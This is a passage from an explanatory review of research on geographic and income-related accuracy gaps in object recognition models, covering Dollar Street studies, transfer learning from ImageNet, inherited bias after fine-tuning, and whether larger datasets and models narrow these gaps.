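Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, in *Exploring Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), tried to find out which of these causes matter most. For each class, they chose as typical the three pictures that a standard network had classified correctly with the greatest confidence. Annotators from Indonesia compared about 14,000 Dollar Street pictures with the typical ones and marked how each differed, choosing from 16 factors such as pose, background, texture and darkness.

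The researchers then calculated an error ratio for each factor:

error ratio = (P(factor | mistake) − P(factor)) / P(factor)

Here P(factor) is the share of all pictures marked with the factor, and P(factor | mistake) is the share among pictures the model got wrong. A ratio of 0 means the factor is as common among mistakes as among all pictures, and a ratio of 1 means it is twice as common among mistakes.

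In one of the paper's figures, CLIP had the right answer among its first five guesses for 93% of pictures from high-income homes and 62% from low-income homes. That is a gap of 31 points, but the text gives 25.7. In the low-income group, texture had the highest error ratio, at 1.7, and objects that were partly hidden or in darker light also stood out. In the high-income group, mistakes were most strongly linked to objects that were small in the picture. Other types of model had similar weaknesses.

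Texture was also the factor that differed most with income. Annotators marked it for 10.2% of pictures from low-income homes and 2.0% of those from high-income homes. They marked background at similar rates for all incomes, which is evidence against unusual settings being the main cause overall. Background still seemed to matter for particular classes, and it was the factor most strongly linked to mistakes in pictures of bathrooms and showers in Africa.

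To test whether differences between objects predict the gap in accuracy, the team compared how often annotators marked each factor for rich and poor homes, one class at a time. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance. If P and Q are the two distributions of marks and M is the average of the two, it is

distance = √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M))

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence described earlier. The distance is zero if the marks have the same distribution in rich and poor homes. Roofs, ceilings and nappies differed greatly, while phones and pens hardly differed. Accuracy fell about three times as much for the quarter of classes that differed most as for the quarter that differed least.

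These results fit the idea that unfamiliar-looking objects cause many of the mistakes, but a quick reading could overstate the role of texture. Only about a tenth of the pictures from poor homes had the texture mark, so even with an error ratio of 1.7, it applied to no more than about 28% of the mistakes there. Part of the result also comes from how the typical pictures were chosen. They were the easiest for a network to recognize, so almost any difference from them would tend to be associated with more mistakes.

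Gustafson and colleagues had more direct evidence from a network trained to rely less on texture. It correctly identified 29.3% of the pictures from low-income households that were marked for texture, compared with 25.2% for an ordinary network trained on the same number of ImageNet pictures. Reliance on texture therefore probably causes some errors, but reducing it raised accuracy by only about 4 percentage points, on a small part of the dataset.

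### Disputed labels

The annotators also disagreed with Dollar Street's own label for 2,476 pictures, or 18.1% of those they saw. The team showed these pictures to a second group of 79 people from several continents. People from the region where a picture was taken rejected its label 49.1% of the time, compared with 46.8% for people from elsewhere.

Gustafson and colleagues conclude that regional differences in what words mean are not an important source of variation in the dataset. But when local people and outsiders both reject a label, the label is most likely wrong. An earlier version of the paper, *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), lists the labels that people rejected most often among the disputed pictures. "Toilet paper" came first, at 88.4%, followed by "refrigerators" at 83.5% and "toothbrushes" at 79.3%. Many poor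 households use something else in place of these items. Neither version reports how the disputed pictures were spread across incomes, which would show how much of the accuracy gap comes from bad labels.

### What CLIP finds in poor homes

In *Bridging the Digital Divide*, Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023) used CLIP to search Dollar Street for each topic by name. They measured its recall in the same way as the later experiments with function labels. CLIP missed 86.5% of the pictures from the poorest quarter. Its recall rose with each richer group, and 137 of the 199 topics with pictures at every income level followed a similar pattern. Seven of the ten countries with the worst results were in Africa.

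CLIP found 7.3% of the toilet paper pictures from the poorest homes and 86.5% of those from the richest, one of the largest gaps for any label. But pictures from poor homes with this label may show leaves, grass, newspaper or water. If a search for toilet paper leaves out a picture of grass, it has worked as most users would want. Nwatu and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP could be expected to do badly on such pictures, and they recommend more flexible labels.

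The search method also makes the gap look larger than testing each picture separately might. A search for a topic with 100 pictures returns only the 100 closest matches, so pictures from rich and poor homes compete for the same places. CLIP might recognise a worn toothbrush but leave it out because 100 other pictures matched the word more closely.

The researchers also compared CLIP's similarity scores, which averaged 0.233 for the poorest quarter and 0.256 for the richest. A picture with a lower score may still get the right label, so this gap is not a difference in accuracy. It could still affect training data, because a quality filter that scored web pictures the same way would discard more of those from poor homes.

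Nwatu and colleagues then averaged CLIP's representations of the pictures for each combination of topic, country and income. The average for toilets in poor Nigerian homes was similar to that for backyards in rich Chinese homes, and the average for beds in poor Malawian homes was similar to that for walls in rich French homes. For topics in poor homes, 47% of the closest matches were unrelated in meaning, compared with 33% for rich homes. The researchers attribute this to greater variety in poor homes, where people improvise more and use fewer standard products. It could also mean CLIP is worse at telling objects in poor homes apart.

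### Finding an object and naming it

Most pictures in Dollar Street and GeoDE show one main object, and the model only has to name it. In a street scene, a model must also find each object and outline it. *Classification Drives Geographic Bias in Street Scene Segmentation* (Nair, Tokas and colleagues, 2024) used this task to separate objects that a model missed from objects that it found but misnamed.

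They took models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs from Germany and neighbouring countries, and tested them on 10,547 street photographs from six continents. They scored each outline by intersection over union:

IoU = area in both outlines / area in either outline

The score measures how closely the model's outline of an object matches the correct one. A perfect outline scores 1, but if the model names the object incorrectly, the score is 0 however good the outline is.

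The team then merged classes that the models often confused. Cars, buses and trucks became one class, so a model that drew a good outline around a bus but called it a car now received credit for the outline. One of the strongest models had the following results for buses.

| Continent | Score for buses | Score after merging classes |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Africa | 0.17 | 0.52 |
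| North America | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| South America | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Asia | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Oceania | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Africa's deficit for buses compared with Europe shrank from 0.26 to 0.02 because the model had found most of the African buses but called many of them cars. Nair and colleagues explain that many buses in Africa are minibuses, which look like large cars or vans in Europe. Motorcycles in Africa and Asia often have thin wheels, and the model mistook many of them for bicycles. Merging motorcycles and bicycles into one class only reduced Africa's motorcycle deficit from 0.22 to 0.12, so poor outlines or missed objects must account for the rest. The gaps for people and cars were small to begin with.

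The researchers measured the differences between continents by dividing the standard deviation of the six scores by their average. In this model, merging reduced that measure by 90% for buses but only 10% for bicycles. The reduction for buses was 29% in Mask R-CNN, an older design. Faster R-CNN, also an older design, scored higher on African buses than on European ones even before merging. The African results come from only 154 photographs with 80 buses.

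Some of the wrong names may again reflect differences in labelling, since annotators may call a minibus a bus in one dataset and a car in another. Nair and colleagues suggest using broader classes when a model has to work in a new region. Broader classes would be enough for a self-driving car that only needs to avoid the vehicle ahead, but not for someone waiting for a bus, who needs to know which vehicles are buses.

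### Few homes, and income mixed up with region

Dollar Street results for single countries are weak evidence. The released dataset has 52 pictures from Somalia and 45 from Canada, both fewer than the average of 95 per home. Nwatu and colleagues note that all the Canadian pictures come from one household. Guatemala was the only low-income country with high recall in their study, but it has 110 pictures, about the average for one home.

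Even the larger groups contain less information than the number of pictures suggests, because pictures from one home share its lighting, its furniture and usually its photographer. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size. For n pictures, with m from each home and a correlation ρ between the results for pictures from the same home, it is

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

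DeVries and colleagues had about 2,372 pictures in each income group. With 95 pictures per home and a correlation of 0.05 between pictures from the same home, these would give about as much information as 416 independent pictures. The margin of error on each group's accuracy would then be roughly 4 percentage points instead of 2. A 10-point gap between income groups would still be clear, but small differences between neighbouring groups might be due to chance.

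Income and region are also hard to separate. Gustafson and colleagues counted the pictures in each combination.

| Region | Low income | Medium income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2,141 | 1,443 | 280 |
| Asia | 1,362 | 8,673 | 1,424 |
| Europe | 0 | 1,443 | 1,455 |
| Americas | 339 | 2,093 | 1,223 |

More than half of the low-income pictures come from Africa, and none come from Europe, so comparing poor and rich homes partly means comparing Africa with other regions. There is some evidence that income also matters in its own right. DeVries and colleagues concluded this from additional results, and Nwatu and colleagues found that CLIP tended to represent toilets, beds and floors in poor homes in Nigeria, Colombia and India as more similar to one another than to those in rich homes. A better test would compare rich and poor homes within each country, but most countries have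 too few homes in the data for that.

Differences in photo quality could also produce a gap. Gustafson and colleagues found almost no correlation between a picture's resolution and CLIP's accuracy, so low resolution is an unlikely cause. Darkness is harder to rule out, and for some uses the errors it causes should still count, because a blind person who uses a phone to identify objects in a dim room needs the software to work in that light.

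### Tests of current models

Most of these results are for models released by 2023. It is hard to find published figures, broken down by income or region, for how accurately the multimodal chat models of 2025 and 2026 name objects in Dollar Street or GeoDE, and such figures may not exist. Without them, the size of the gap in the systems most people now use is unknown.

The closest recent studies did not measure recognition accuracy. *Beyond Words* (2025) used Dollar Street's family photographs to test whether pictures of richer or poorer people change multimodal models' answers to questions about values. Nwatu and colleagues included SigLIP 2 in their experiments with function labels, but they tested how well it could search for pictures.

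*STAMP* (2026), which proposes a way to predict how well image models will do on unfamiliar pictures, reports accuracy on Dollar Street. The models it ranked highest were more accurate at every income level, but the gain in percentage points was larger for richer homes. It used only 1,600 pictures, from households with incomes of $210 to $1,841 a month. That range excludes the poorest quarter of Dollar Street's pictures, on which earlier models did worst.

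## What a pre-trained model carries into a new task

When developers adapt a pre-trained network to their own task, the new model can inherit useful visual skills, but also false associations and blind spots from the older data. How much it inherits depends on how they adapt the network and what their own pictures show.

### Keeping most of the network and replacing the end

A network processes a picture in layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. The lowest layers respond to edges and colours, and the higher ones to more complex patterns. The last layer but one turns the picture x into a list of numbers f(x), known as its features. ResNet-50, a widely used design, produces 2,048 of them. The final layer then calculates a score for each class:

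scores = W f(x) + b

Here W is a table of weights with one row per class, b holds one more number per class, and the model's answer is the class with the highest score. After training on the ImageNet contest, W has 1,000 rows. These rows are no use to a clinic that grades eye disease from 0 to 4, so its developers replace the final layer with one that has five rows of random numbers and keep all the other layers.

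The developers can then train the network in two ways. In a linear probe, they freeze the layers they kept and train only the new one. With ResNet-50 and five classes, they train about 10,000 numbers and leave more than 23 million unchanged. A linear probe is quick and needs few pictures. But it can use only the distinctions that f(x) already contains, so if two kinds of stove have the same features, no choice of W can separate them.

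Full fine-tuning continues training every layer from its pre-trained values, so the features can adapt to the new pictures. This takes more computation, and with very few pictures the network may learn patterns that appear in the dataset only by chance.

To measure what pre-training contributes, researchers also train the same design from scratch, with random starting weights in every layer.

### Do better ImageNet models make better starting points?

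*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) tested all three methods on 12 other datasets, using 16 network designs that scored between 71.6% and 80.8% on ImageNet. The datasets had between 2,040 and 75,750 training pictures each and covered food, birds, cars, aircraft, pets, flowers, textures, scenes and everyday objects.

They compared each network's ImageNet accuracy with its average accuracy on the 12 datasets. Before averaging, they converted each accuracy p to log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. The correlation was 0.99 for linear probes and 0.96 for full fine-tuning. It was only 0.55 for networks trained from scratch, and for those networks it was too weak to be statistically significant on the seven datasets with fewer than 10,000 pictures.

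The 0.99 correlation holds only for networks trained on ImageNet in the same way. When Kornblith and colleagues used publicly available versions, the correlation for linear probes was low and not significant. They traced this to four training settings, including label smoothing, which discourages a network from assigning too high a probability to one answer. These settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point but changed the linear-probe results about as much as switching from the worst network to the best. The settings mattered much less when the networks were fine-tuned.

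Fine-tuning a pre-trained network beat training it from scratch in 189 of 192 combinations of network and dataset. But the gain was tiny on two datasets that require fine distinctions, one of car models and one of aircraft types. Pre-training raised the accuracy of Inception v4, the best network on both, from 92.7% to 93.3% on cars and from 88.8% to 89.0% on aircraft. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that network designs developed on ImageNet carry over to new tasks more reliably than the features learned from its pictures.

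### Six datasets that did not come from the web

All 12 of those datasets came from the web, many of them through keyword searches on Flickr or Google. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) repeated the fine-tuning experiment with six datasets collected for practical purposes. They used 19 networks with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% and tuned the training of each extensively.

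The table covers networks that score above 70% on ImageNet, which is close to the range in the earlier study. The last column shows how many points the score on each task rose, on a scale of 0 to 100, for every 10-point increase in ImageNet accuracy.

| Dataset and task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain per 10 ImageNet points |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech Camera Traps: naming wild animals | 0.17 | 1.1 |
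| APTOS: grading diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Human Protein Atlas: locating proteins in cells | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| SIIM-ISIC: detecting melanoma | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Cassava: diagnosing leaf disease | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| EuroSAT: classifying land use from satellites | 0.05 | 0.0 |

These correlations should not be compared directly with the earlier 0.96, because each is for a single dataset, while the 0.96 is based on averages over 12 datasets, which removes much of the noise. The gains are better evidence. On four of the six tasks, a network that scored 10 points higher on ImageNet scored at most half a point higher on the task itself.

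One possible reason is that the tasks were already nearly solved. This fits EuroSAT, where every network above 60% on ImageNet scored at least 98.5%, but not the eye-disease task, where larger input images, extra training data and more data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) raised scores by at least 3 points, while newer network designs gave no significant improvement. Fang and colleagues also ruled out the number of classes as the main cause, because they found a strong correlation on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. The training sets were about as large as those in the earlier study, and network size did not predict results either.

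Their explanation is that web-scraped test sets resemble ImageNet because they come from the same source. People chose to put these pictures online, with words that let a search engine find them. A network that gets better at one sample of such pictures will probably get better at another. A camera trap, by contrast, takes a picture when something moves, so the animal may be at an awkward angle or out of the frame. By a standard measure of distance between sets of images, the six practical datasets were further from ImageNet than the 12 web-scraped ones.

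How closely a task's pictures resemble ImageNet's cannot fully explain how much the task gains from networks that perform better on ImageNet. Microscope pictures of proteins look nothing like ImageNet's, yet that task gained the most. Pictures of cassava leaves, taken with an inexpensive camera for a competition run by Makerere University's AI lab, look much more like ImageNet's, but the gain there was almost nothing.

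Changing the pre-training data sometimes helped where changing the network's design had not. Fang and colleagues compared networks of the same design and found that those pre-trained with CLIP, on much larger and more varied web data, did better than those pre-trained on ImageNet in the camera-trap, protein and cassava tasks. The effect was less clear on the other three tasks.

### ImageNet and medical images

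Medical images are a hard test of ImageNet pre-training. An ImageNet photograph usually has one clear subject, while a doctor looking for diabetic eye disease searches a picture of the retina for tiny red dots. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect the disease, starting from either ImageNet weights or random ones. They tried large standard designs and much simpler ones of their own.

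They scored each network by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. Guessing gives 50%.

| Network (millions of weights) | All images: random start | All images: ImageNet start | 5,000 images: random start | 5,000 images: ImageNet start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (23.6) | 96.4 | 96.7 | 92.2 | 94.6 |
| Simple network, CBR-LargeT (8.5) | 96.2 | 96.2 | 93.6 | 93.9 |
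| Simple network, CBR-LargeW (8.4) | 95.8 | 95.8 | 93.6 | 93.7 |

With about 200,000 images, pre-training made almost no difference. With 5,000, it raised ResNet-50's score by 2.4 points but barely helped the simple networks, which did better than ResNet-50 when all of them started from random weights. Much of the apparent benefit of ImageNet pre-training therefore came from compensating for a network that was too large for the task. On chest X-rays, pre-training slightly improved results for some conditions and slightly worsened them for others.

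Raghu and colleagues also compared each layer before and after training. Only the lowest two groups of layers stayed noticeably closer to their starting point with ImageNet weights than with random ones, so the networks reused little beyond simple patterns. Some of the benefit did not depend on ImageNet's patterns, because random weights with the same spread of sizes as the pre-trained ones also made training much faster.

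Later studies found larger benefits. Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2026) tested newer designs on four retinal tasks in *Compact vision models match domain-specific foundation models*. Pre-trained networks were on average 5 to 18 percentage points more accurate than those trained from scratch. The largest gain came on a dataset of more than 140,000 images, so a shortage of images does not explain it. The task was harder, since a network had to give the exact grade of disease, and three of the four designs trained from scratch were transformers, which tend to need more data than older designs. The researchers also used almost no data augmentation. The averages only roughly measure the effect of pre-training, because the pre-trained group included designs that the researchers did not train from scratch.

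The evidence that pre-training on medical images works better than pre-training on ImageNet is mixed. In the same study, RETFound, a model with 303 million weights pre-trained on retinal images, was the most accurate on only one of the four tasks. It scored 71.2% on that task, compared with 69.6% for a general network less than a tenth of its size.

In *ImageNet, RadiologyNET, or RadImageNet?*, Kršul, Vičević and colleagues (2026) compared pre-training on ImageNet with pre-training on two radiology collections of 1.3 and 1.9 million images. They fine-tuned five network designs on CT scans, MRI scans and X-rays. ImageNet gave the best average result in 12 of the 15 combinations of design and scan type. RadiologyNET was best in the other three, all on CT scans, which make up more than half of its images. One design did worse on all three tasks when it started from RadImageNet than when it started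 from random weights, and its RadImageNet version failed in nine of ten runs on MRI scans. Kršul and colleagues used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every network, so some of these failures may come from the training settings rather than the medical images.

The same disagreement appears in earlier work. RadImageNet's creators reported that it beat ImageNet on eight tasks, but a replication found that ImageNet did better on most of the tasks it tested. *Rethinking Domain‐Specific Pretraining by Supervised or Self‐Supervised Learning for Chest Radiograph Classification* reports that models pre-trained on chest X-rays were mostly no better than models pre-trained on ImageNet at choosing which X-rays to label first.

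A hospital's own images may be more useful than a general medical collection. According to *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025), continuing to pre-train a model on as few as 30,000 chest X-rays from one centre can make it outperform openly available radiology models at that centre.

### Associations learned without labels

Pre-trained networks also contain associations that nobody intended to teach them. In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, Steed and Caliskan (2020) looked for such associations in iGPT and SimCLRv2, two models trained on the ImageNet contest pictures without their labels. iGPT learned by predicting the next pixel, and SimCLRv2 by matching altered copies of the same picture.

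Their method adapts a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair, for example, men with careers and women with families. For each picture w of a man or a woman, they took its average similarity to pictures of careers and subtracted its average similarity to pictures of families:

s(w) = average cos(w, career) − average cos(w, family)

The effect size is the average of s for men minus the average for women, divided by the standard deviation of s across both groups. Zero means no difference, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large. It was 0.62 for iGPT and 0.74 for SimCLRv2, so both models placed men closer to careers.

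At least one of the two models showed the known human bias in 8 of 15 tests, and both did in 5. One of the eight tested a harmless bias, the preference for flowers over insects. Both models associated Black people with weapons and white people with tools. The main test of race, which compared pleasant and unpleasant pictures, found no significant bias, and its result leaned in the opposite direction from the human bias. Many of the tests without a clear result used fewer than ten pictures of each group, too few to rule out a bias.

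The models Steed and Caliskan tested were trained without labels, so the associations must have come from the pictures. Removing ImageNet's offensive categories for people would not remove these associations, because people also appear in pictures of ties, bicycles and kitchens. But Steed and Caliskan measured the models' features, and associations there may or may not affect a model's answers after fine-tuning.

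### Associations that survive fine-tuning

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain with a very simple model why an association might survive. Suppose the model has one weight for each feature, held in a list w, and estimates the probability p that a picture x shows a dog. The correct answer y is 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat. Each training step changes the weights by

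change in w = −η (p − y) x

where η is the learning rate. Every change is a multiple of x. If one feature records whether a person is present, and no picture in the new dataset has a person in it, that feature is always zero and its weight never changes. Whatever the model learned about people beforehand stays exactly as it was, however long the training lasts.

Real networks share features between layers, so the argument applies to them only loosely. The researchers tested it by pre-training a network on pictures in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did. They then fine-tuned it on 485 dogs and 485 cats, with no people in any picture. A person in a picture still pushed the final model towards "dog", whether they froze the kept layers or trained the whole network.

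Another experiment used a network pre-trained to tell old faces from young ones on images of 4,000 old men, 1,000 old women, 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women. After fine-tuning only on women, half of them old and half young, the model still tended to call men old. With pre-trained layers frozen, it did so even after fine-tuning on equal numbers of old and young men and women.

The researchers had created both of these associations on purpose, but they also found some that ImageNet already contained. A network trained on ImageNet tends to label pictures with a chain-like pattern as chain-link fences. The researchers fine-tuned such a network on CIFAR-10, which has no fences, then laid a chain-like pattern over the test pictures. The network's predictions shifted heavily towards one class, while those of a network trained only on CIFAR-10 did not. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures,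 so fine-tuning on a large dataset doesn't protect against an earlier association if nothing in that dataset contradicts it.

Fine-tuning on data that contradicts an association learned in pre-training can remove it. Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures, so that the pre-trained model associated the square with dogs, and then placed the same square on random images in the new dataset. Fine-tuning the whole model removed the association, but a linear probe, which trains only a new final layer, did not remove it completely.

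### How much new data overwrites an old bias

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, measured how many pictures it takes to overwrite a bias from pre-training. They pre-trained one network to tell men from women, so that its features would depend strongly on gender, and others to detect things such as hats. They then fine-tuned every layer of each network on 1,024 celebrity photographs to recognise 11 attributes, and compared how often each network wrongly detected an attribute in women and in men.

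The gender-trained network was more biased than the others for only four of the 11 attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. The difference disappeared with more pictures, at around 512 for earrings and 4,096 for eye bags. The network inherited more bias when an attribute was harder to see than gender, and when the attribute was more closely linked with gender in the new data.

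The mix of pictures in the fine-tuning data mattered as well as the number. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags, and the model's false-alarm rate was 46 percentage points higher for men. Raising the women's share to 30% in the fine-tuning data cut the gap to 27 points and left the AUC at 0.88. At 40%, the gap was 5 points and the AUC was 0.85. Giving more weight to the existing pictures of women, which requires no new photographs, had a similar but smaller effect. Weighting them to the equivalent of a 30% share cut the gap from 45 points to 34.

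The researchers also tested networks on kinds of object missing from pre-training, which is closer to the problem of unfamiliar homes. They fine-tuned the networks on 128 pictures of 15 household objects and tested them on Dollar Street.

| Pre-training data | Dollar Street's share of the fine-tuning pictures | Accuracy on Dollar Street (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10% | 8.4 |
| GeoDE | 10% | 13.1 |
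| ImageNet | 20% | 21.7 |

The other fine-tuning pictures came from COCO, a dataset of pictures mostly from richer countries. Replacing about 13 of them with Dollar Street pictures helped more than switching to a geographically balanced pre-training set. But all the accuracies are very low. Each model had five guesses, and five random guesses among 15 names would be right a third of the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence for comparing the two changes than for predicting how well either would work in practice.

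The 20% share is not a general rule. In a similar test on faces, raising the kind of picture missing from pre-training from 10% to 30% of a set of 128 made up for its absence in only 6 of 12 cases. With 1,024 pictures, it did so in 8 of 12.

### When an inherited bias persists

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more persistent biases because they froze layers. That explains the linear probe results, but the associations with dogs and with fences also survived full fine-tuning. The studies also differed in their new data. The celebrity photographs included men and women with and without each attribute, so training could correct the link with gender, whereas the pictures of dogs and cats had no people in them, so training could not correct the association with dogs.

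An inherited bias is therefore most likely to persist when developers freeze most of the network, have only a few hundred pictures, or use pictures with the same correlation as the pre-training ones. It can also persist when the new dataset is large but never shows the feature the bias concerns. A clinic that fine-tunes a network on patients with light skin, for instance, gives it little chance to unlearn a mistake about dark skin.

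Fine-tuning can also erase the benefits of pre-training. When Pouget and colleagues fine-tuned on English data after global pre-training, they lost most of the gain on landmarks.

### Current vision-language models

Many current systems that answer questions about pictures join a pre-trained image model to a language model. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) built ten such systems, each with a different version of CLIP. The ten versions had similar accuracy but different amounts of bias. The researchers froze CLIP and the language model and trained only a small network that connects them, first on more than half a million captioned pictures and then on sets of questions and answers.

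More biased versions of CLIP did not reliably produce more biased systems. The team checked 28 combinations of bias measure, task and group, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. For example, a version of CLIP that did better on lighter-skinned people did not reliably lead to a system that did the same. The researchers' explanation is that the connecting network adapts the output of every version of CLIP to suit the language model, which makes the outputs more alike. The average similarity between the systems' representations of the same pictures rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 after it.

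This is weaker evidence against inheritance than it looks. With ten systems, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, and the strongest one here was 0.61. The test also compares the systems only with one another, so it would miss a bias that all ten had inherited equally. The amount of bias also depended on the test pictures. For example, the version of CLIP with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on pictures with guitars.

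Experiments on text models point the other way. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), researchers swapped the fine-tuning data of two language models and measured their cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement known from psychology. The biases depended mostly on the pre-trained model and only slightly on the fine-tuning data. These are different biases from a link between gender and careers, so the results may not conflict. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still describes the sources and effects of bias in such models as "poorly understood".

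Zero-shot classification is a simpler case because it involves no new training data that could overwrite what the model learned from the web. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) examines models used in this way, and Ramos and colleagues cite it as showing that CLIP's biases affect the results. A developer can reword the class names or choose another model, but has no fine-tuning step in which to correct the biases.

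## Whether larger datasets and larger models close the gaps

So far, larger datasets have clearly helped models with rare languages and with telling where a picture was taken, but have done much less to help them recognise ordinary objects in poor homes. These results only partly support the common expectation among developers that gaps between countries and incomes will shrink as datasets and models grow.

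### The case for scale

A model needs examples of a thing to learn to recognise it. If the thing appears in a share p of all web pictures, a random collection of N pictures will contain about N × p examples. A type of stove that appears in one in 10 million pictures would probably be missing from a collection the size of the ImageNet contest's training set, but 10 billion pictures would include about a thousand examples, without anyone having to search for the stove by name or even know that it existed.

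The same argument supports larger models, because a small model may learn only the most common things in a varied collection. Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022) made this case early in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*. They randomly selected a billion public Instagram pictures from outside the European Union and used no labels or quality filter. A sample of 10 million came from 192 countries. They trained networks to give matching outputs for altered copies of the same picture. The largest network had 10 billion weights.

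They then fine-tuned each network on 127,000 labelled ImageNet pictures and tested it on 16,073 Dollar Street pictures, counting a picture as correctly identified if the right answer was among the network's five best guesses.

| Pre-training | Low-income homes (%) | High-income homes (%) | Gap (points) | Low-income error rate ÷ high-income error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, with labels | 48.3 | 77.9 | 29.6 | 2.3 |
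| Instagram, same network design | 59.5 | 86.0 | 26.5 | 2.9 |
| Instagram, 10 billion weights | 59.7 | 86.6 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The Instagram networks were more accurate for every income group, and accuracy rose by the most percentage points for low-income homes. But errors fell by a larger proportion for high-income homes, so the ratio of low-income to high-income error rates increased. Enlarging the network to 10 billion weights added only 0.2 points for low-income homes. Goyal and colleagues credit the diversity of the Instagram pictures for the improvement, although the first two networks also differed in training method.

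Scale narrowed the gap more for faces. For each face in one collection, the researchers searched another for the most similar face and checked whether the two had the same gender label. A network trained on ImageNet without labels found a face with the same gender label 31 percentage points more often for men than for women. Training the same network design on Instagram pictures reduced the difference to 9 points, and using a network with 10 billion weights reduced it to 2. Instagram is full of faces, so a billion random pictures from it include many women and men, but they may include few clay stoves.

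### Ninety-eight models on Dollar Street and GeoDE

*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) tested 98 models, from small networks trained on ImageNet to CLIP models trained on 2 billion captioned pictures. It measured geographic disparity, the largest difference in accuracy between any two regions. In practice this was the difference between Europe, where the models did best, and Africa, where they did worst.

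They also found that each 10-point gain in ImageNet accuracy came with a gain of about 14 points on ObjectNet and on two sets of drawings and other artistic renderings, but only about 5 on Dollar Street. Some of that lag probably comes from labels. Models trained on ImageNet had to answer with its classes, such as "manufactured home" for a home, and a better model may be no more likely to give such answers.

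On Dollar Street, accuracy rose almost twice as fast in Europe as in Africa. The gap between the two was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest. On GeoDE, accuracy rose at similar rates across regions, and the gaps did not clearly grow or shrink in better models.

The tripling depends on the weakest models. The ResNets had an average gap of 14.5 points on Dollar Street and the best CLIP model had a gap of 17.0, a much smaller increase. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the CLIP models could answer with Dollar Street's own labels.

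### Why a weak model has a small gap

A model that is wrong about nearly everything cannot have a large accuracy gap between regions. For example, suppose the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) are 2.5 times as high for European pictures as for African ones, however good the model is. Three imaginary models would then score as follows:

| Accuracy in Europe (%) | Accuracy in Africa (%) | Gap (points) | African error rate ÷ European error rate |
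|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 1.1 |
| 45.0 | 24.7 | 20.3 | 1.4 |
| 95.0 | 88.4 | 6.6 | 2.3 |

From the weak model to the middling one, the gap more than triples and European accuracy rises 1.7 times as fast as African accuracy, even though the odds ratio stays the same. The pattern that Richards and colleagues found on Dollar Street could therefore arise without newer models becoming more specialised in European homes. Accuracy on Dollar Street was low enough for this to matter, since one model trained on ImageNet averaged only 23.5% there, compared with 65.4% on GeoDE, where the regions improved at similar rates.

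The best imaginary model has a small accuracy gap in percentage points, but its error rate is more than twice as high in Africa as in Europe. A shrinking gap in points can therefore also be misleading. In Goyal's experiment, the accuracy gap between rich and poor homes was 2.7 points smaller with the largest Instagram network than with the ImageNet network. But the odds of a right answer were 4.4 times as high for rich homes as for poor ones with the Instagram network, up from 3.8 times with the ImageNet network.

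Someone deciding whether to use a model in a poor home mainly needs to know its accuracy there, which rose in both studies as models improved. Someone comparing the fairness of two models learns more from each model's accuracy in rich homes and in poor homes than from any single measure of the gap.

Richards and colleagues also plotted the disparity against model size and training set size. It did not shrink as either increased. On average the disparity got slightly larger, but the margins of error were too wide to establish a trend.

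### Retraining one layer

The same team then narrowed the gap without a larger model. They took a network pre-trained on ImageNet and retrained only its final layer on part of Dollar Street.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Dollar Street (%) | 23.5 | 76.8 |
| Regional gap on Dollar Street (points) | 17.1 | 5.5 |
| Accuracy on GeoDE (%) | 65.4 | 77.0 |
| Regional gap on GeoDE (points) | 4.9 | 1.6 |

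Much of the large gain on Dollar Street probably came from learning the dataset's labels. For example, the retrained model no longer had to call a home a "manufactured home". The GeoDE results cover only 20 kinds of object, but they are better evidence because the model had not trained on any GeoDE pictures. They suggest that the frozen layers already captured many of the visual differences needed to recognise objects in African homes, and that the old final layer used them poorly.

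### From 1 billion to 100 billion pictures

Most of the 98 models differed in several ways at once. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, varying only the amount of data. They collected 100 billion captioned pictures from the web, ten times as many as the largest dataset reported before. They removed harmful images and personal information but did not filter by quality or language. From these pictures, they also drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion.

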